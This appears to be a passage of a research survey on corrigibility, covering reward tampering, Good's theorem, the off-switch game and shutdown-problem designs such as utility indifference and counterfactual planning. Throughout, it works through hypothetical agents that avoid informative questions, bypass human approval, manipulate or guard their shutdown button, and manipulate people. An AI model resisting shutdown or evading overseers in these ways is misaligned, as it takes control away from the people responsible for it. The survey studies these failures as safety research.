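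Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, let an agent check each new experience before learning from it. The agent simulates further training with and without the experience, scores both resulting policies by its present estimate of reward, and keeps the experience only if it doesn't lower the score. If the estimate is within ε of the truth for both policies, then for any experience the agent keeps,

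> true value with it ≥ score with it − ε ≥ score without it − ε ≥ true value without it − 2ε

This partly addresses the worry about approximate models, although it concerns a different rule from Everitt and Hutter's. The guarantee applies to one experience at a time, so small losses could add up.

In four grids and three simulated robot tasks, the method did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. One of the grids was a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch makes rocks appear to be worth 10. Opryshko and colleagues also tried discarding every experience whose reward differed much from the agent's prediction, which resembles the consistency rule. In the grid where they tested this, the agent lost useful information and never reached the best policy. This is consistent with the cake-or-death problem, in which disagreement between the models wasn't a sign of tampering.

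The method needs initial data free of tampering. Without such data, the agent did no better than the ordinary learner. An agent whose reward model was frozen after training on the initial data matched the true-reward agent in five of the seven tasks, so the check often added little. In a task about watering tomatoes, a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The method worked there only after Opryshko and colleagues gave the agent a model of the world that the bucket couldn't distort. Everitt and Hutter had feared that something close to such a model would be too hard to specify.

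## Whether such an agent wants to learn more about its goal

An agent that can't tamper with its evidence can still decline to look at it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under fairly ordinary conditions, an agent with a single model has no reason to decline free information, because such information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of the argument in a 1931 article by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had also proved the result in a note he left unpublished, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). An agent with two models can fail to meet the theorem's conditions, and it may then avoid the information it most needs.

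### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent has to choose an action a, which is worth u(a,s) in state s. Let b be the best action by its present probabilities. If the agent first sees some evidence e, it can pick the best action given e, so before looking it expects to get

> Σ P(e) max Σ P(s | e) u(a,s) ≥ Σ P(e) Σ P(s | e) u(b,s)
>
> = Σ P(s) u(b,s)

where the maximum is over actions. The first line holds because the best action given e is at least as good, given e, as b. The second line is conservation of expected evidence, and it leaves exactly what the agent would get by doing b now.

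Suppose the kiosk that has to choose between cold drinks and newspapers puts even odds on a street fair. It stocks newspapers and expects to earn 4. If it can first see a free forecast that is right 90% of the time, it expects to earn more. When the forecast predicts a fair, the kiosk stocks drinks and expects 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. When it predicts no fair, the kiosk stocks newspapers and expects 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.8. The average is 5.1. If the forecast were right only 55% of the time, the kiosk would stock newspapers either way and still expect to earn 4.

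Information is "free" only if it has no price and looking at it doesn't change the available actions, the value of the outcomes or the facts the agent is asking about. Reading the last page of a detective novel first costs nothing, but it spoils the rest of the book. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false".

For an agent with two models, the proof's most important assumption is one that Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, quotes from Skyrms: the agent must be certain that it will update by conditionalization and then choose the best action. The first line of the proof uses the same probabilities to forecast the evidence and to choose the later action. Suppose instead that the kiosk's planning model, P, treats the forecast as a coin toss, but the kiosk will decide using a goal model that treats it as 90% reliable. Under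 P, there is a 50% chance that the forecast will be for a fair and the kiosk will stock drinks, worth 3, and a 50% chance that it will stock newspapers, worth 4. The average is 3.5, which is 0.5 less than if it always stocked newspapers, so the kiosk would give up as much as 0.5 to avoid hearing a free forecast. This is reasonable under P, because an agent that doesn't trust its later self, and so violates the reflection principle, has good reason to keep some evidence from it.

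### Seeking and avoiding the same question

The feedback service has a different motive, because its score is its own estimate. Its goal model starts with an estimate of 0.5, and an honest form is 90% reliable. If the planning model assigns probability p to the user being satisfied, the expected estimate after sending the form is 0.18 + 0.64p. Sending the form is therefore expected to raise the estimate if p is above 0.5 and lower it if p is below 0.5.

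| Probability of satisfaction, by P | Estimate without asking | Expected estimate, 90% reliable form | Expected estimate, 99% reliable form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.628 | 0.692 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.308 | 0.212 |

The service in the top row would accept a loss of up to 0.128 to send the form, even if it couldn't use the answer. The service in the bottom row would accept a loss of up to 0.192 to avoid sending it, and the better form gives it a stronger incentive not to ask.

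Avoiding a question can do harm when the answer would be useful. Suppose the pessimistic service, with p = 0.2, can also swap its delivery for a replacement worth 0.3 to any user. If it doesn't ask, its estimate stays at 0.5, so it keeps the original delivery and scores 0.5. If it asks, it gets a tick with probability 0.26 and keeps the delivery, which it now estimates at 0.9. Otherwise it makes the swap. By P's figures, asking would raise the average value to the user from 0.2 to 0.18 + 0.222 = 0.402. But the service's own expected score from asking is 0.26 × 0.9 + 0.74 × 0.3 = 0.456, which is less than 0.5, so it doesn't ask, even though asking carries no penalty. The agent in the grid avoided asking its parents for the same reason.

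None of this contradicts Good's theorem, which assumes that evidence is free. A composite reward depends on the evidence as well as the state, so evidence is never free for an agent that maximises one.

### What one person expects another to learn

The table illustrates the theorem by Kartik and colleagues that Anne expects a signal to move Bob's belief towards hers. With more than two states, the theorem also requires the priors and the signals to be ordered. If Bob leans higher than Anne, the ratio of his probability to hers must never fall as the state rises. Likewise, for any two signals, the ratio of the higher signal's probability to the lower one's must never fall as the state rises. Anne also expects a more informative signal to move Bob's estimate further towards hers.

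The direction of the movement follows from conservation of expected evidence. Bob expects his estimate to stay the same on average. Anne, whose estimate is lower, gives more probability than he does to low signals, and low signals produce low estimates, so she expects his estimate to fall on average.

Kartik and colleagues apply the theorem to people who decide whether to take a costly test of their ability. An employer then pays them according to its estimate of that ability. Only those with favorable enough private information take the test. The person who is just willing to take it knows they are the weakest of the group and expects a more informative test to show it. Making the test more informative therefore leads fewer people to take it.

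If the signals aren't ordered, a pessimist can have a question worth asking. Suppose satisfaction runs from one to three stars. P is almost sure that the user would give one star, while Q is almost evenly split between two and three, with an average of about 2.5. If the agent can ask only whether the user would give two stars, P expects a "no". That answer would make Q rule out two stars, and its average would rise to nearly three, further from P's estimate. The example adapts one in the paper's appendix.

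In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016), a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects from the project, and the politician can design and run any public test of it at no cost.

| Benefit of the project | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's probability | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
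| Bureaucrat's probability | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.7 |

The politician thinks the bureaucrat is already too optimistic, and she expects a full test to lower his effort to 1.1, which would be bad for her. But she can commission a test that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, he knows the benefit is either 1 or 2, and his effort rises to (0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) / 0.6 = 1.83. She gives the second result a probability of 0.9, so she expects his effort to average 1.8.

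Suppose there are at least three states, the receiver's action equals his expectation of the state, and the sender's payoff is a smooth function of that action whose slope is never zero. Alonso and Câmara prove that some test then benefits the sender for almost every pair of priors. With a common prior and a payoff like the politician's, no test would benefit the sender. The theorem assumes that both sides know they disagree, that neither rules out a state the other allows, that the sender has no private information, and that both agree how likely each result is in each state.

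If P takes the politician's role and Q the bureaucrat's, the result is troubling for value learning. The agent can expect to raise its goal estimate by choosing what to ask, even though every question is honest, every answer is true, and the goal model interprets each answer correctly given its prior. A real agent has fewer questions available than the politician, so the theorem gives an upper limit on what it could gain. Everitt and Hutter's consistency rule would block these questions, along with many useful ones.

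The disagreement doesn't give the politician any new ways to change the bureaucrat's mind. The possible pairs of later beliefs correspond one to one with those under a common prior, and only the probabilities she assigns them differ. Alonso and Câmara also note that exchanging probability for utility would give her the bureaucrat's prior and a reweighted utility function, but that this function is often hard to interpret or defend. The same seems true for a goal model.

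### The off-switch game

The best-known use of Good's reasoning in AI safety is a small game in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. A rational human allows the action only if U is at least 0, so waiting is worth the average of U with negative values replaced by 0. That is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

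Neth illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's creators. Rob, an AI assistant, can book Alice an expensive hotel or ask her first. He believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. Asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, because Alice will approve 60% of the time and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still gains by asking, but only by 0.5 instead of 8.

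Human error can remove it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

> σ² × (average slope of the human's response) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

The slope measures how much more readily the human approves as U rises. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting for the human helps if the robot is unsure and the human's choices track U closely. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch, because a toddler's choices don't track U closely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports, so designers can't simply make it very unsure. They also point out that the switch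 is the robot's only source of information in this game. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

The robot in this game uses one prior both to predict the human's choice and to value the action. If it uses two models instead, the result can fail even when the human is perfectly rational. Suppose the action is worth either 1 or −1. Q assigns a probability of 0.8 to the action being worth 1, while P assigns 0.1 and so predicts a 90% chance that the human will press the switch.

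| Model the robot uses | Acts at once | Switches itself off | Waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q for everything | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| P for everything | −0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| P to predict, Q to judge | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |

The robot would wait if it used either model alone, but it acts at once when it uses both. It scores the action by its current estimate and predicts that the human will correct that estimate and object to the action, so it bypasses the human.

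### A wrong reward function and a noisy answer

A robot with a single model can also ignore the switch if the model is wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey studies a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The robot doesn't know θ and takes advice from a human who does. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong and gave the robot 2 + 52θ instead. A robot with this error believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever the human recommends.

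Adding an off switch doesn't help. Shutting down is worth 0, the faulty robot thinks that carrying on is worth at least 2, and no message about θ can change that. The robot doesn't object to hearing the command, but it is already certain that obeying would be a mistake. The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and losing 50 in those cases is an average loss of 2.5. The game's highest possible payoff is 2, so the human expects to lose whatever advice they give. The error here is in the reward function, though Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same trouble.

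If the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the human can recommend the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an expected value of 0.9. This fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works, because the faulty robot will avoid them.

Carey also criticises a safety check by Smitha Milli and colleagues, in which the robot obeys for a trial period and keeps obeying if its model predicted the human's choices badly. Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always picks the good one, so the robot's predictions look perfect. It then stops obeying and performs the bad one every time. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is full of errors.

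Neth gives two reasons why even a robot without such errors might not defer. The first is that it might not value learning. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, and some people may want robots that are more cautious about the worst case or that don't assign a precise probability when they can't. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing decision theories for them. An agent that gives any probability to updating by some rule other than conditionalization will also face some decision in which it should refuse free information. Exact conditionalization takes too much computation in general, so a sensible machine should doubt that it will always update that way. The kiosk that refused the forecast is an extreme case, since it is sure that its later self will use the wrong model.

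The second reason is that the human's answer may be misleading. Alice might misspeak, lie or deceive herself. Let Rob think that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her, and that her answer is wrong with probability ε. Asking and obeying is then worth

> 0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking outright is worth 40, so Rob stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Good's theorem still holds for Rob, because it would lose nothing by listening if it could hear the answer and then do as it liked. But at ε = 2% it would book the hotel whatever Alice said. Wanting to learn is therefore separate from being willing to obey. This difference doesn't appear in the original game because a perfectly reliable answer is always worth obeying.

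Neth accepts that Rob is right not to obey an unreliable answer that it has good reason to doubt, provided Rob's prior is reasonable. But designers turned to uncertain robots because they couldn't write down the right reward function, and the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down. Suppose the better prior for Alice is the wider one, from −40 to 60, with ε at 2%. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 0.98 × 30 − 0.4 × 0.02 × 20 = 17.48, and booking outright is worth only 10, but Rob still books outright because its own prior is more optimistic.

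### Different information and different priors

A robot may also decline to ask because it has seen something that the human hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even if the human is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the robot. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The human knows which operating system version she is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

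| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. She does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is partly because the human can now infer from being asked that the code is modern.

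If the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without loss, as in the original game. But Garber and colleagues construct cases in which telling the human more makes the assistant ask less often. Letting the assistant send her a limited number of messages can have the same effect. In these cases, the extra information makes possible a better plan that involves less asking. Asking less is no loss if the payoffs capture everything the human cares about, but Garber and colleagues warn that they may not.

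Both players in this game start from the same prior, and the paper leaves different priors to future work. Private information and a different prior are easy to confuse because either can lead to the same forecast of another person's beliefs, and Kartik and colleagues use their theorem for both. But the remedies differ. If the assistant could describe the code in full, the human could make every decision herself without making the outcome worse, whereas talking can't settle a disagreement about priors in the same way.

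The same test applies to the two models inside an agent. Suppose the pessimistic feedback service gives satisfaction a probability of 0.2 because P has been updated on a complaint and Q has not. Once Q is updated on it too, its estimate also falls to 0.2. Sending the form then no longer changes the expected estimate, so the service has no reason to avoid sending it. But if P started at 0.2 and Q at 0.5, Q isn't missing any evidence that P has. A tick on an honest form raises P to 0.69 and Q to 0.9, and Q's odds of satisfaction are still four times P's. With enough honest answers about the same user, both models will approach the truth, and the gap between their probabilities will close.

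## Agents built to plan on a deliberately false model

More evidence would close that gap, but some designers deliberately create one that evidence can't close. They have an agent choose its actions with a model they know to be false, so that it has no reason to cause or prevent a certain event, usually its own shutdown. In the off-switch game, a robot leaves its switch alone because it is unsure of its goal and expects the human to know better. By contrast, an agent that plans on the false assumption that nobody will ever press its switch gains nothing by guarding it, even if it is certain of its goal.

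### What a shutdown should be worth

Thornley (2024, *The Shutdown Problem*) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to influence the button, even when this leaves them worse off. Nayebi (2026) still uses much the same requirements.

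The obvious design scores the agent by its normal goal if nobody presses its shutdown button, and gives it a fixed score for shutting down if someone does. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves that the fixed score can be too low or too high. Suppose the agent will score 10 if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. By giving up 1 point of its normal score, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%.

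| Score for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Makes a press unlikely | Makes a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If being shut down scores 0, the agent will give something up to protect itself. If it scores 20, the agent will give something up to get itself shut down, and Soares and colleagues warn that an agent unable to reach its shutdown button might deliberately cause harm so that people press it. A score of 10 works because the agent does equally well whether or not it is shut down. But if it later finds a way to score 15 by running, it again has a reason to protect itself.

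Designers could add penalties for tampering with the button, but the agent would still have a motive to resist and would search for ways to do so that the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They would prefer an agent that never has a motive to resist.

### Utility indifference and effective disbelief

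Utility indifference removes the motive by adjusting the shutdown score to match whatever the agent would otherwise have expected. Let p be the chance that someone presses the button after the agent does a. Let N be the agent's expected normal score if nobody presses it, and S its expected shutdown score if somebody does. When the button goes down, the agent also receives a bonus of N − S. Its expected score for a is then

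> (1 − p) N + p (S + N − S) = N

The agent may know the chance that the button will be pressed, but it plans as if that chance were zero. Once the button is pressed, the agent can no longer change the bonus, so it maximises its shutdown score and stops.

Armstrong and O'Rourke use a similar bonus to move an agent smoothly from one reward function to another. They note that the arrangement is unstable, because the agent would expect to lose nothing by deleting the bonus from its own program.

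They also describe a simpler method, which they call effective disbelief. The agent receives a constant c if an event Z happens and its ordinary reward R if it doesn't, so a policy is worth

> P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × (expected R if Z is impossible)

If the agent can't change the chance of Z, only the last factor depends on its policy, and the agent behaves as if Z were impossible. This is the exchange of probability for utility with a weight of zero on Z. If Z is a coin landing heads, the agent will bet on tails at any odds, because its utility doesn't count what it loses when the coin lands heads.

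Planning on a false model can improve an agent's behaviour. The concert robot that hands out wristbands scores an average of 0.99 per customer by giving one to everybody, and only about 0.50 by judging by looks, because staff check 1% of customers. If the designers count the robot's score only for customers whom staff check, the robot acts as if staff check everyone. A customer who looks too young has a one in three chance of being old enough, so giving that customer a wristband is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, while withholding it is worth 0, and the robot goes back to judging by looks.

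### Tying the button to a lottery ticket

Utility indifference has a loophole. The agent may be able to raise N, the expected score given that nobody presses the button, by choosing the circumstances in which the button is pressed. Suppose N is 10, and the agent can spend 1 point on a lottery ticket that has one chance in a thousand of winning 100. It can also wire the button to be pressed if the ticket loses. N then counts only the outcomes in which the ticket wins, so it rises to 10 − 1 + 100 = 109. Because the agent is indifferent to being shut down, it buys the ticket and wires the button, even though this shuts it down 999 times out of 1,000.

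*The best value indifference method (so far)* describes the same failure in an agent that treats the chance of an event as fixed at its initial value. If the event starts with a 50% chance and the agent arranges for it to happen only if a ticket wins, the agent acts as if the ticket had a 50% chance of winning. *Forum digest: corrigibility, utility indifference and related control ideas* (2015) summarises a diagnosis by Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, that utility indifference can be interpreted as shifting the agent's probability distribution, and that an agent with a shifted distribution still does stupid things.

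The remedy in *The best value indifference method (so far)* keeps the agent's beliefs about the world accurate and corrects its goal estimate instead. If an action would raise the expected probability of a goal, the method subtracts the rise from each estimate the agent might reach after acting. The pre-ticked form raises the feedback service's expected estimate from 0.5 to 0.86, so subtracting the rise of 0.36 would leave 0.54 after a tick and −0.26 without one. A probability can't be negative, so the method uses the closest valid pair that still averages 0.5, which is about 0.53 and 0. The service then expects no gain from the form, and nobody can exploit its bets about the world. After many corrections, however, the agent may pursue a different goal from the one people want it to have.

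### Taylor's three-sided die

Having the agent imagine an intervention also closes the lottery loophole. The agent predicts what would happen if some outside force held the button up, instead of what is likely given that the button stays up. The ticket's result has no effect on that force, so the agent values the ticket at its true 0.1 points and doesn't give up 1 point for it.

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor gives a construction that builds the outside force into the world. A hidden mechanism rolls a three-sided die that the agent never sees. With a tiny probability ε, the die lands on a, and the mechanism holds the button up however hard anyone pushes. With the same probability it lands on b, and the mechanism pulls the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent's utility is

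> U = ½ [die shows a] × (normal goal) + ½ [die shows b] × (shutdown goal)

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. The agent therefore cares only about the two rare cases, and in both of them nobody's pushing affects the button. It has no reason to press the button or to stop anyone else from pressing it. It still obeys, because if it sees the button down, the only case that matters to it is b, in which it should shut down. Until then it prepares for both goals by collecting resources and putting off important decisions.

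Taylor identifies two problems with this agent. One is that it will take bets that make sense only if the button has nothing to do with what people intend. Suppose an outsider offers a ticket that pays $1 if the button stays up when somebody pushes it or goes down when nobody does. Let h be the chance that somebody pushes it.

| | Chance of a mismatch | Fair price of the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities, with ε at one in a million | εh + ε(1 − h) = 0.000001 | $0.000001 |
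| Probabilities the agent acts on | ½h + ½(1 − h) = 0.5 | $0.50 |

The agent puts the probability of a mismatch at one half whatever the value of h, because a mismatch occurs if the die shows a and somebody pushes, or if it shows b and nobody does. As long as the agent values money equally under both goals, it will pay 40 cents for the ticket. If a million such agents each buy one, they pay $400,000 in total and about one of them collects a dollar. This is a terrible bet, but it isn't a Dutch book, because the agent's prices are consistent and it could win.

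Taylor credits the other problem to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*. It concerns what people would do if the button failed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they will try to press it, and that they will bomb the agent if it stays up, cutting its normal score from 10 to 0. If the die shows a, the button is certain to fail, so the agent expects a normal score of 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it can manipulate people into never attacking, and doing so takes 1 point off its score, it expects 9. It therefore manipulates them, unless this does more damage under the shutdown goal. In reality, the button almost always works, and the chance of an attack is one in five million.

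Taylor explains that both problems arise because the agent ignores cases that make up nearly all the real probability, including every case in which the button responds to people. In the remaining cases, the button's position lacks its usual connection to people's intentions.

### A learning world and a planning world

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, gets a similar effect without a hidden mechanism. The agent learns as accurate a model as it can of the world it acts in, which Holtman calls the learning world. Its program uses this model to construct a planning world that differs in some chosen respect. The agent works out the best action in the planning world and then performs it in the real one. To protect a stop button, the designers leave the stopping mechanism out of the planning world. People in the planning world can still press the button, but pressing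 it doesn't stop the agent, so the agent makes no plans to prevent a press.

The same method can protect a terminal through which people send the agent new reward functions. Suppose the agent's current reward function counts paperclips. The agent can make 10 paperclips now, or use the time to break into the terminal and install a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 at the next step. An agent that plans with an accurate model breaks in, even if it has to fight the people guarding the terminal with only a 1% chance of winning. In Holtman's planning world, the current reward function scores every later step, whatever the terminal receives. Breaking in therefore brings no reward, so the agent makes paperclips. It does the same in the real world, where people can still replace its reward function, and it then plans with the new one.

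This removes only the direct incentive. The agent might still use the terminal as scrap metal to make paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying more easily obtained metal nearby. The agent might also plan to threaten people unless they help make paperclips. If the people in the planning world think as real people do, a threat will work better once the agent has blocked their access to the button.

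The difficulty that Taylor illustrates with bombs appears here too. Holtman describes simulations in which people in the planning world physically attack the agent because they have no working terminal. This has complicated effects on the agent's behaviour in the real world. Designers could give the people in the planning world better weapons, so that the agent expects to lose a fight and doesn't start one. But Holtman warns that this may make the agent with the terminal more dangerous.

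Another gap is that an agent that builds a helper machine has no reason to give it a stop button, because the button would only reduce output in the planning world. Holtman adds an interlock that stops the agent if its expected score in the planning world exceeds a limit. This prevents the agent from finishing the helper if the interlock triggers before the helper is running, but if it triggers later, the agent stops and the helper keeps going. Holtman describes the general problem of stopping such helpers as unsolved.

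### Two subagents with opposite beliefs

John Wentworth and David Lorell have proposed a design for a simple version of the shutdown problem, and the design is also meant to handle helpers. It divides the agent into two subagents with opposite false beliefs. One pursues the normal goal and plans as if an outside force will keep the shutdown button from being pressed, while the other pursues the shutdown goal and plans as if an outside force will press it. The agent takes a default action unless both subagents agree on a different one.

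Wentworth and Lorell expect the subagents to strike a bargain immediately. The first believes the button will never go down, so it offers to give up all control if it does. The second offers to give up all control if the button stays up. Whichever subagent turns out to be right then controls the agent, as the designers want. Before that, the second subagent can veto any helper that would score worse than the default action on the shutdown goal, as a helper that nobody could switch off probably would. Choosing the default is difficult, though, because if it is to do nothing and the shutdown goal ranks no action higher, the second subagent will veto everything.

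Wentworth and Lorell were least sure of their claim that the agent would leave the button alone, and a commenter challenged it with three equally likely cases.

| Case | Score by the normal goal | Score by the shutdown goal |
|---|---|---|
| The button goes down | 0 | 0 |
| The button stays up | 0 | 0 |
| The agent gains control of the button | 6 | −6 |

The subagents must agree in advance what to do in the third case. Suppose each one conditions on the button position it believes in. If they agree to keep the button up, the first subagent averages the last two cases and expects 3. If they agree to press it, the first subagent counts only the second case and expects 0. The second subagent expects 0 if they keep the button up, since it then ignores the third case, and −3 if they press it. Both therefore agree to keep the button up, so the agent manipulates its own button. As with the lottery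 ticket, each subagent benefits from choosing which futures it counts.

The reply was that the subagents imagine an intervention rather than conditioning. On that reading, the third case counts no matter what they agree to do in it. The first subagent expects 6/3 = 2 either way and the second expects −2 either way, so neither gains anything by controlling the button. The commenter accepted this but saw a different danger. Both subagents think the button will move, or not move, by itself, so neither cares whether people can reach it, and both would be happy to have it locked in a vault full of sensors.

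*Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem* examines a related design in which the subagents hold ordinary beliefs and choose whatever maximises the product of their utilities, a standard solution to bargaining problems. Together they act as a single agent that expects one score if the button is pressed and another if it isn't. Unless the two scores are equal, this agent has the motive that Soares and colleagues described. Because the design leaves out the false beliefs, the post presents this result as a warning about filling in the details of the proposal, not as a refutation.

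Internal trades can also affect the button without changing the overall chance of a press. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes an agent that won't accept a net shift of probability between two groups of outcomes but will manipulate the button to improve the outcomes within one group. For example, suppose an agent would make 10 paperclips in a good market and 2 in a bad one, the two markets are equally likely, and people plan to press the button only in the good one. If the agent reverses their plan, the chance of a press is still one half, but the agent now runs in the good market instead of the bad one. The chess player that swaps its goals before a coin toss uses the same method. Wentworth and Lorell's subagents should have no reason to do this, because each expects the button to be in the same position in both markets.

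Trades with outsiders are a harder problem. Wentworth and Lorell concede that bets with agents who hold ordinary beliefs might create some incentive to manipulate the button. The subagents are also as easy to exploit as Taylor's agent. If people are equally likely to push the button or leave it, each subagent thinks there is an even chance of a mismatch, so both would approve of paying 40 cents for Taylor's ticket. One person suggested adding a third subagent that has accurate beliefs, cares only about money and trades with the other two until the agent's prices become sensible. They had no argument either way on whether its trades would bring back a reason to influence the button.

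### When the impossible happens

Some designs would give the agent an actual belief that the event has zero probability. No evidence can raise a prior of zero, so the agent has to explain any evidence of the event in some other way.

In an online thought experiment, an agent is certain that nobody assassinated John F. Kennedy. If it had been in charge of his security in Dallas, it would have sent the guards home. After the shooting, it would decide that the films were fakes and the body was a double's, and it would expect someone to confess soon. When nobody confesses and all the new evidence points to an assassination, the agent concludes that the conspiracy has made no mistakes so far and comes to expect more of the same. If it investigates thoroughly enough, it may even favor a miraculous explanation, in which the gunman missed and the president's head exploded at the same moment from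 unrelated causes. By then its predictions about the future are almost the same as everyone else's. A false belief about the past can therefore lose most of its effect on an agent's predictions, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use such a belief to control an agent indefinitely.

Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp, which also comes on by mistake one time in 10,000 when nobody has pressed the button. An agent that thought a press had a 10% chance will be about 99.9% sure the button was pressed when the lamp comes on. An agent that has ruled out a press will be certain that the lamp is faulty, and may try to repair it. Effective disbelief doesn't prevent this. An agent that has accurate beliefs but doesn't care what happens after a press will also repair the lamp, because its actions matter to it only if the lamp is faulty. The designers therefore have to specify separately what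 the agent should do after a press, as they do in utility indifference by giving it a shutdown goal.

A false belief about the future can also distort beliefs about the present. An agent that is sure nobody will press its button tomorrow might infer that its operators have left the building. To prevent this, designers can make the false belief about a random event instead, such as noise on a wire that cancels the button's signal. The agent then expects the noise and doesn't need to revise its beliefs about the operators. This works only if the agent can't predict the noise from what it already knows.

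### Defending a false model

One can defend these agents as rational because, as Holtman points out, we can describe the real-world agent as maximising a reward for following its own program. But Holtman acknowledges that any behaviour counts as rational on such a description, so we can't use it to judge whether the agent's owner should be happy with the behaviour.

Predictability is a better argument for planning on a false model. A supporter of counterfactual planning argues in an online discussion that people are very good at predicting others who plan sensibly from a specific false belief, such as the belief that global warming is a hoax. Likewise, an engineer who knows how the planning world differs from the real one can predict the agent by asking what a sensible planner would do in the planning world. This should work well for a single bet. Prediction is harder when that world contains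 people who react to the agent, and Holtman calls the effects of the simulated attacks counter-intuitive.

The losses from planning on a false model may be acceptable. When a commenter raised the betting problem for Wentworth and Lorell's design, someone replied that it need not rule the design out, since we should expect controllable agents to be inefficient in some ways. Another participant objected that a solution to the shutdown problem isn't supposed to make the agent less capable, and Thornley's requirement of competence supports that reading. A designer could forbid bets about the button, but many ordinary decisions depend on the same mistaken probabilities, including whether to lock the room that the button is in. People might accept an agent that loses money on bets if they can switch it off, but manipulating people because of what they might do if the button failed is much harder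 to accept, since preventing that kind of behaviour is one of the reasons for having a button.

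## What Bayesian decision theory says about acting on a wrong model

Designers who give an agent a false belief about its shutdown button know which part of the model is false. Most wrong models are wrong by accident, and the agent using one doesn't know which part is wrong. Bayesian decision theory tells an agent to update by Bayes' rule and maximise expected utility, but many of its guarantees assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. If it isn't, the model is misspecified. Statisticians and economists have mostly studied agents with a single misspecified model, though some of their results also explain why two models in the same agent can disagree forever.

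### The closest hypothesis can be the worst guide

Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time, but a learner considers only two hypotheses, 5% and 60%, and initially thinks them equally likely. After 100 tosses with 30 heads, Bayes' rule puts the odds in favour of 60% at about 1.2 million to one.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions a misspecified learner's probabilities end up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. Later theorems, such as the one that Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, describe this set as the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If p is the true distribution and q is a hypothesis, the divergence is

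> D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The reason is simple when there are only two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂. After t observations, the odds of h₁ against h₂ are roughly

> prior odds × exp( t × [D(p‖h₂) − D(p‖h₁)] )

The effect of any difference in divergence therefore grows exponentially as observations accumulate. For the coin, the divergence is 0.184 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.324 for the 5% one, so the learner settles on 60%.

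Now someone offers the learner even-money bets on either side of the coin.

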